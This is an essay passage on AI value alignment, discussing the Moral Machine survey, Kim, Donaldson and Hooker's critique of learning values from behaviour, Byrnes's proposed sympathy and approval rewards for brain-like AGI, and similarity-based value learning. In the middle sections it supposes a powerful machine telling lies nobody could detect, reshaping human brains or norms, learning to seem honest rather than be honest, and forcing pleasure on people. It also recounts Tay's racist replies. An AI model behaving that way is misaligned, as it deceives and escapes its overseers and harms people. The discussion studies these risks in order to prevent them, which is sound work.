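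On the Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, visitors choose whom a self-driving car should save when it cannot save everybody. The site has collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries, which researchers have used to estimate how much weight people put on saving the young rather than the old, or women rather than men. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, point out that designers can keep racial prejudice out of such a system by leaving race out of the dilemmas, but that this is itself an ethical choice. It is surely the right choice, but it is the designers who make it, and they leave the public's other preferences unchanged.

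Voting on the corrections would not remove the difficulty. Another team treated the Moral Machine responses as ballots. Each option earns points according to how people rank it, and the option with the most points wins. The same three authors had objected to this approach in an earlier paper, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They noted that legislators in Pennsylvania once voted, 77 to 45, to deny black men the right to vote, a decision in which the men who stood to lose most had no say.

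Another possibility is to train a machine on the judgements of experts, as Susan and Michael Anderson did with professional ethicists. Kim and colleagues reply that ethicists often disagree, and that their intuitions are much like everyone else's. We would also need to know the right answers already to check that ethicists are right more often than other people. Burnet raised the same problem when he asked Hutcheson for a test of the moral sense.

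*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers on making AI systems act in line with human values. It defines alignment as an ongoing process that includes balancing the conflicting demands of groups with different values. An ongoing process allows people to revise earlier corrections, as later Pennsylvanians could, but someone still has to decide how much weight each group's demands get.

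Even if everyone agreed on the corrections, engineers would have to build them into a machine. A natural goal to give it would be whatever an idealised version of us would want if we knew more. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, writes that he does not know how to give the kind of machine he studies such a complicated goal, and he has looked to human dispositions instead.

### Building in sympathy and the wish for approval

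In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers a hypothetical "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence that would learn and plan as the human cortex does. It would get its abilities mainly by pursuing rewards, whereas language models get most of theirs by imitating human writing. Nobody has built such a machine, so Byrnes's proposal is untested.

Byrnes thinks the brain has a reward function too. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he describes a reward as a signal in the brain. Eating cheese triggers this signal in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not the reward. Whatever the animal was thinking of just before the signal then comes to seem good in itself, and so the animal acquires a desire for it.

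Some of these signals concern other people. Byrnes sorts them by whether we see someone as a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about us. If Ruth is thinking about Tom, she can get four kinds of reward:

| | Tom is not thinking about Ruth | Tom is thinking about Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth sees Tom as a friend** | Sympathy Reward: she is pleased if he is happy | Approval Reward: she is pleased if he feels good about her |
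| **Ruth sees Tom as an enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: she is pleased if he suffers | Provocation Reward: she is pleased if she upsets him |

The friendly rewards can also be negative, for example when Tom is in pain or disapproves of her. Sympathy Reward is close to what Hutcheson called the "publick sense", and Approval Reward produces much of what he called the love of honour. Byrnes suggests that a single brain circuit produces all four rewards, but neuroscientists have not yet found the cells that would register whether someone is a friend or an enemy.

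Byrnes would give a machine the two friendly rewards and probably leave out the hostile ones. The machine would first need concepts of human emotions, which it might form by watching many videos. Programmers would find and label these concepts so that the reward function could use them. They would also add detectors for faces and speech so that the machine paid attention to people. It would then talk and work with people who were pleased or displeased with what it did. Byrnes notes that the programmers, unlike the parents of teenagers, could choose whose approval it cared about.

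In this scheme, a thought alone can trigger a reward. Byrnes gives the example of a spider. If the brain punished us only for seeing a spider, we would learn to close our eyes. It is safer if believing that one is nearby also feels bad, so the brain extends its response from the sight to the thought. For the same reason, we can feel bad about a friend suffering in another city, or feel good when we imagine somebody admiring us.

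Byrnes thinks people imagine how others would react to them perhaps 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. When a girl whose friends like baggy jeans puts on a pair, she briefly pictures their reaction and feels a faint version of the pleasure their approval would give her. Byrnes calls this pleasure pride. He noticed it in himself when he wondered why he rereads his essays after someone he admires praises them. He thinks he imagines that person reading each paragraph and liking it. In time, people come to want the qualities their friends and heroes admire, and to see themselves as having them.

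He thinks an ordinary reward would not have this effect. If an engineer pressed a hidden reward button whenever she noticed a robot following a rule, he thinks the robot would learn to want her to notice it following rules. He hopes a machine with Approval Reward could take pride in following the rules.

### Too much sympathy, or too little

A machine with Sympathy Reward alone would aim for people to feel as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. Byrnes fears that it might strap everybody to tables on heroin drips, or kill us all and fill the universe with whatever feels pleasure most efficiently. Sympathy also gives people some reason to slip a harmless happiness drug into a miserable friend's drink without asking. Most of us would not do it, and Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, which leads people to respect each other's wishes and take pride in doing so.

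This explanation works only where people admire respect for others' wishes. Byrnes mentions that sympathy once led people to impose lobotomies on the unhappy, and the doctors who performed them presumably had colleagues who approved.

The machine might also care about the wrong things. Byrnes thinks that human sympathy starts with cues such as faces, voices and ways of walking, and spreads from there. It reliably extends to family members but not to bacteria. People differ on the cases in between. Some care about flies, and someone who has always ignored bees may start to care about them after reading an essay or because her friends do. A machine whose sympathy spread too little might be as indifferent to us as we are to bacteria, and one whose sympathy spread too far might spend resources that people needed on the welfare of teddy bears.

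Sympathy can also motivate us to sympathize with fewer people. Another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about, and we can relieve our discomfort by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, or convincing ourselves that he is fine. Hutcheson's argument from compassion relied on the fact that people often do not look away. Byrnes finds this puzzling too, and attributes it partly to the pleasure of seeing oneself as compassionate.

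He would tune the machine to care about people and to treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. Such a machine would be simpler to build than one with its own views about how to treat animals. But animals would then depend entirely on human sympathy, and would be unprotected where people lack it.

### When nobody can catch the machine

Byrnes's third worry is that people follow norms because they might get caught breaking them. He presents this as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist.

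The pessimist first argues that a very powerful machine with a desire for status could get more of our admiration by altering our brains than by behaving well. It might also lie. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed, which stops him because he really could be caught. A machine far cleverer than we are could think of lies that nobody could discover, and then nothing would stop it from telling them. The pessimist concludes that the wish for approval makes people cooperate only when they have roughly equal power.

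The optimist accepts that some of our desires for approval work like this but thinks that pride is different. People can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them, because the character doesn't exist. The pessimist points out that some people write stories in which their favourite character compliments them. Smith's impartial spectator is also imaginary, which is one reason we cannot win him over with lies.

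The pessimist replies that pride needs occasional contact with real people who might find us out. People behave strangely when isolated for long, and unchecked power tends to corrupt them. The optimist offers the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power for 30 years and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that engineers might find out why people need this contact and build a machine that doesn't need it, though the pessimist doubts they could.

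The optimist then examines Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who would not much mind. Yet he will happily contradict someone in public when he is sure he is right, knowing that the person will think less of him. If he feared only disapproval, he would worry more about contradicting people than about being caught in such a lie. He seems to want to live up to a picture of himself as honest and correct, even in private.

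Byrnes concludes that motives like this can survive a great difference in power, but only if a machine acquires them in the right way. His argument shows that he is not simply afraid of disapproval. It is weak evidence about a very powerful machine, because it rests on one man's introspection, and he has never been in a position where nobody could catch him.

The pessimist also fears that sympathy would eventually override pride. A machine that respected social norms might slowly shift them until people accepted a future of pure pleasure. The optimist thinks that a machine which took pride in its conduct would notice the drift and resist it. He also argues that sympathy would override every other motive if it were very strong and have no effect if it were very weak, so at some strength in between it must matter without taking over. The pessimist more or less grants this but points out that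 nobody knows what that strength is. Byrnes sides with the optimist insofar as he thinks the problem can be solved in principle. But the optimist's second argument shows only that some balance exists, and a balanced machine could still do a great deal of harm.

The values a machine learns depend heavily on what it takes pride in. Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. Bob's friends might admire connoisseurs, or Bob might love wine, come to admire others who love it, and so feel proud to be like them. Byrnes distrusts the first route for machines. Suppose a machine wants the approval of a man called Hugh, who sometimes approves of honest answers and sometimes of answers that only seem honest. Both kinds of answer earn his approval, and seeming honest is easier to learn than honesty because Hugh reacts to how honest an answer seems.

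Byrnes would therefore start by giving the machine a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, which he thinks could grow into pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He wants the machine to be a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", and admits that this resembles him. He argues that a machine that only wanted to be helpful would still flatter us, because most people do not think it is kind to keep pressing a disagreement. He says he hates his plan and expects it to fail, but the alternatives seem worse to him.

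### How punishment gets started

One of Byrnes's readers doubted that Approval Reward could explain why people punish those who break norms. If Carol's friends admire honesty, she can win their approval by being honest. She can also win it by punishing a liar, but only if they already take punishment as a sign that she values honesty. If nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody would take punishment as a sign of that, so nobody would punish to win approval. The reader concluded that approval could keep punishment going but that some other motive must have started it. Hutcheson had made a similar argument against tracing morality to the love of esteem.

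Byrnes answered in two steps. In the first, which involves no norms, Alice wants pizza for dinner and her sister Beth wants sushi, but their parents will buy only one. Beth's pleading makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice begins to see her as an enemy, gets angry and enjoys annoying her. Everyone learns from scenes like this that people get angry about things they dislike.

In the second step, people use what they have learned. Carol admires Doris, and Doris admires honesty. If Carol gets angry with Ella for lying, Doris will infer that Carol cares about honesty too. Carol enjoys anticipating this, so she has a reason to be angry with Ella. The same would be true if Doris cared about baggy jeans, which explains why people also punish harmless offences against fashion.

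Byrnes admitted that he had not worked out in detail how Alice comes to see Beth as an enemy. The reader found the account plausible but wanted more detail on that step. The answer also causes some difficulty for Byrnes's plan. Punishment starts with Alice's anger, which comes from the hostile rewards that he would probably leave out of a machine. He is not worried, because a machine could oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. It could also copy people who already punish. But Smith thought we judge that someone deserves punishment by sharing the victim's resentment. A machine without resentment might want J. to have his lunch but have no sense that the neighbour deserved a reproach.

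### From what people value to what machines ought to do

Even if engineers overcame all these problems and built a machine that responded to J.'s neighbour exactly as people do, we could still ask whether its responses were right. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker argue that value learning often commits the "naturalistic fallacy", which they define as drawing a conclusion about what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. An example is "Few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical".

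Kim and colleagues illustrate the danger of learning from people's behaviour with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn conversation from users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair that learned by watching pedestrians did better, keeping to the right as they did. But its designers had shown it considerate pedestrians, and Kim and colleagues suggest it might have become a "demon wheelchair" if it had learned on a crowded street in New York.

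An engineer can avoid the fallacy by adding a premise:

1. People value honesty.
2. Machines ought to have the values that people have.
3. So machines ought to value honesty.

This argument is valid, but Kim and colleagues reject the second premise. Most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would do harm. Kim and colleagues also call the premise self-defeating, because people do not want to have all the values they see in others.

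The point about cheating is weaker than it looks, because a man who cheats on his expenses usually thinks it is wrong, at least when his colleagues do it. A machine that learned from his moral judgements rather than his conduct would not learn to cheat. Slavery is a harder case, because many people in slave-owning societies approved of it, and a machine that learned from their judgements would have learned to approve of it too.

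Engineers could answer this objection by changing the premise to the claim that machines ought to act in ways that people would approve of if they were informed and impartial. This premise is about what ought to be, so the argument commits no fallacy, and it does not require a machine to copy the verdicts of slave owners. But somebody still has to defend the premise, and data about what people approve of will not justify it.

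A child who comforts a crying friend has not derived an "ought" from anything, and a machine with Sympathy Reward need not either. But the engineers who built in sympathy and left out spite do need a moral premise to justify that choice. Kim and colleagues are therefore right that observation alone cannot justify a machine's values, though it may be enough to produce them.

One proposal is to anchor the machine to principles that do not come from observation, such as a version of the Kantian test. Suppose someone steals a watch from a shop because he would like it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would tighten their security and he could not get away with it. He cannot consistently suppose that everyone acts on his reasons, so the theft is wrong.

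On this approach, people's opinions still matter as facts. Drivers in some countries think it wrong to push into traffic without waiting for a gap, while drivers in others expect it and make room. A machine would have to find out what local drivers accept before applying the test, but it would not take its principles from their opinions.

This is a sensible way to combine principles with observation, but the principle itself still seems to forbid paying a credit card bill on time, as in Blackburn's example. The relocation objection also applies. Kim and colleagues base the test on the consistency that reason requires, and J.'s neighbour could ask why he should care about that kind of consistency.

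### Cases nobody has judged

A machine will meet cases that nobody taught it about, so it needs some idea of which cases are alike. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a robot that takes some sweets and gets a penalty. The robot should learn from this to avoid other actions that people consider harmful, without having to try each of them.

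In the simplest version of their mathematics, a learner knows people's scores for two actions, y₁ and y₂, and has to predict the score of a third. If the new action resembles each known one to degree c, and the known ones resemble each other to degree d, the prediction is

c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d).

Suppose people score stealing sweets and stealing a bicycle at −10 each, and the new action is taking a parcel from a doorstep. If c, the resemblance between the new action and each old one, is 0.6, and d, the resemblance between the two old ones, is 0.5, the learner predicts −8. A learner that set c at 0.2 instead would predict only about −2.7 and might well take the parcel. An equally large mistake about d, setting it at 0.1, would give about −10.9, which is closer to −8. So mistakes about how new cases resemble old ones matter more than mistakes about how the old ones resemble each other.

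Wynn and colleagues tested the idea with 50 actions described in words. In each of 1,000 rounds, a program chose one of ten actions and received a reward based on the score people had given that action. The programs differed in which actions they treated as similar. Those that matched people more closely in this respect learned faster, chose fewer harmful actions and did better on new actions. The researchers found this for ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness.

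None of these programs had information about why people object to theft, so a learner can manage without it in cases fairly similar to those it learned from. Unfamiliar technology is harder. According to Byrnes, if a machine keeps learning from people's reactions, it may reach situations in which those reactions no longer track what they were supposed to. If it stops learning, its old lessons may lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. He leans towards letting it keep learning, because people do.

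The evolutionary origin of moral feelings is a poor guide for a machine that learns human values. Hamilton's rule explains why parents came to love their children, yet an adopted child may share no more of their genes than a stranger's child does. A machine that took the spread of genes to be the point of parental love would advise parents to neglect an adopted child, and nearly everyone would be appalled.

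Knowing how moral feelings work is more useful than knowing which cases look alike. Suppose a household robot had mended the neighbour's roof, and he had given it no lunch and never repaid it. A learner that went by resemblance might conclude from the long day's work and the missing thanks that he had behaved badly again. A learner that knew people blame him for how he treated J. because they imagine being J. would first need to establish whether the robot feels anything. If it feels nothing, there is no grievance for people to share. If people cannot agree whether it does, the learner could not work out what the neighbour owes the robot just from knowing how sympathy works.
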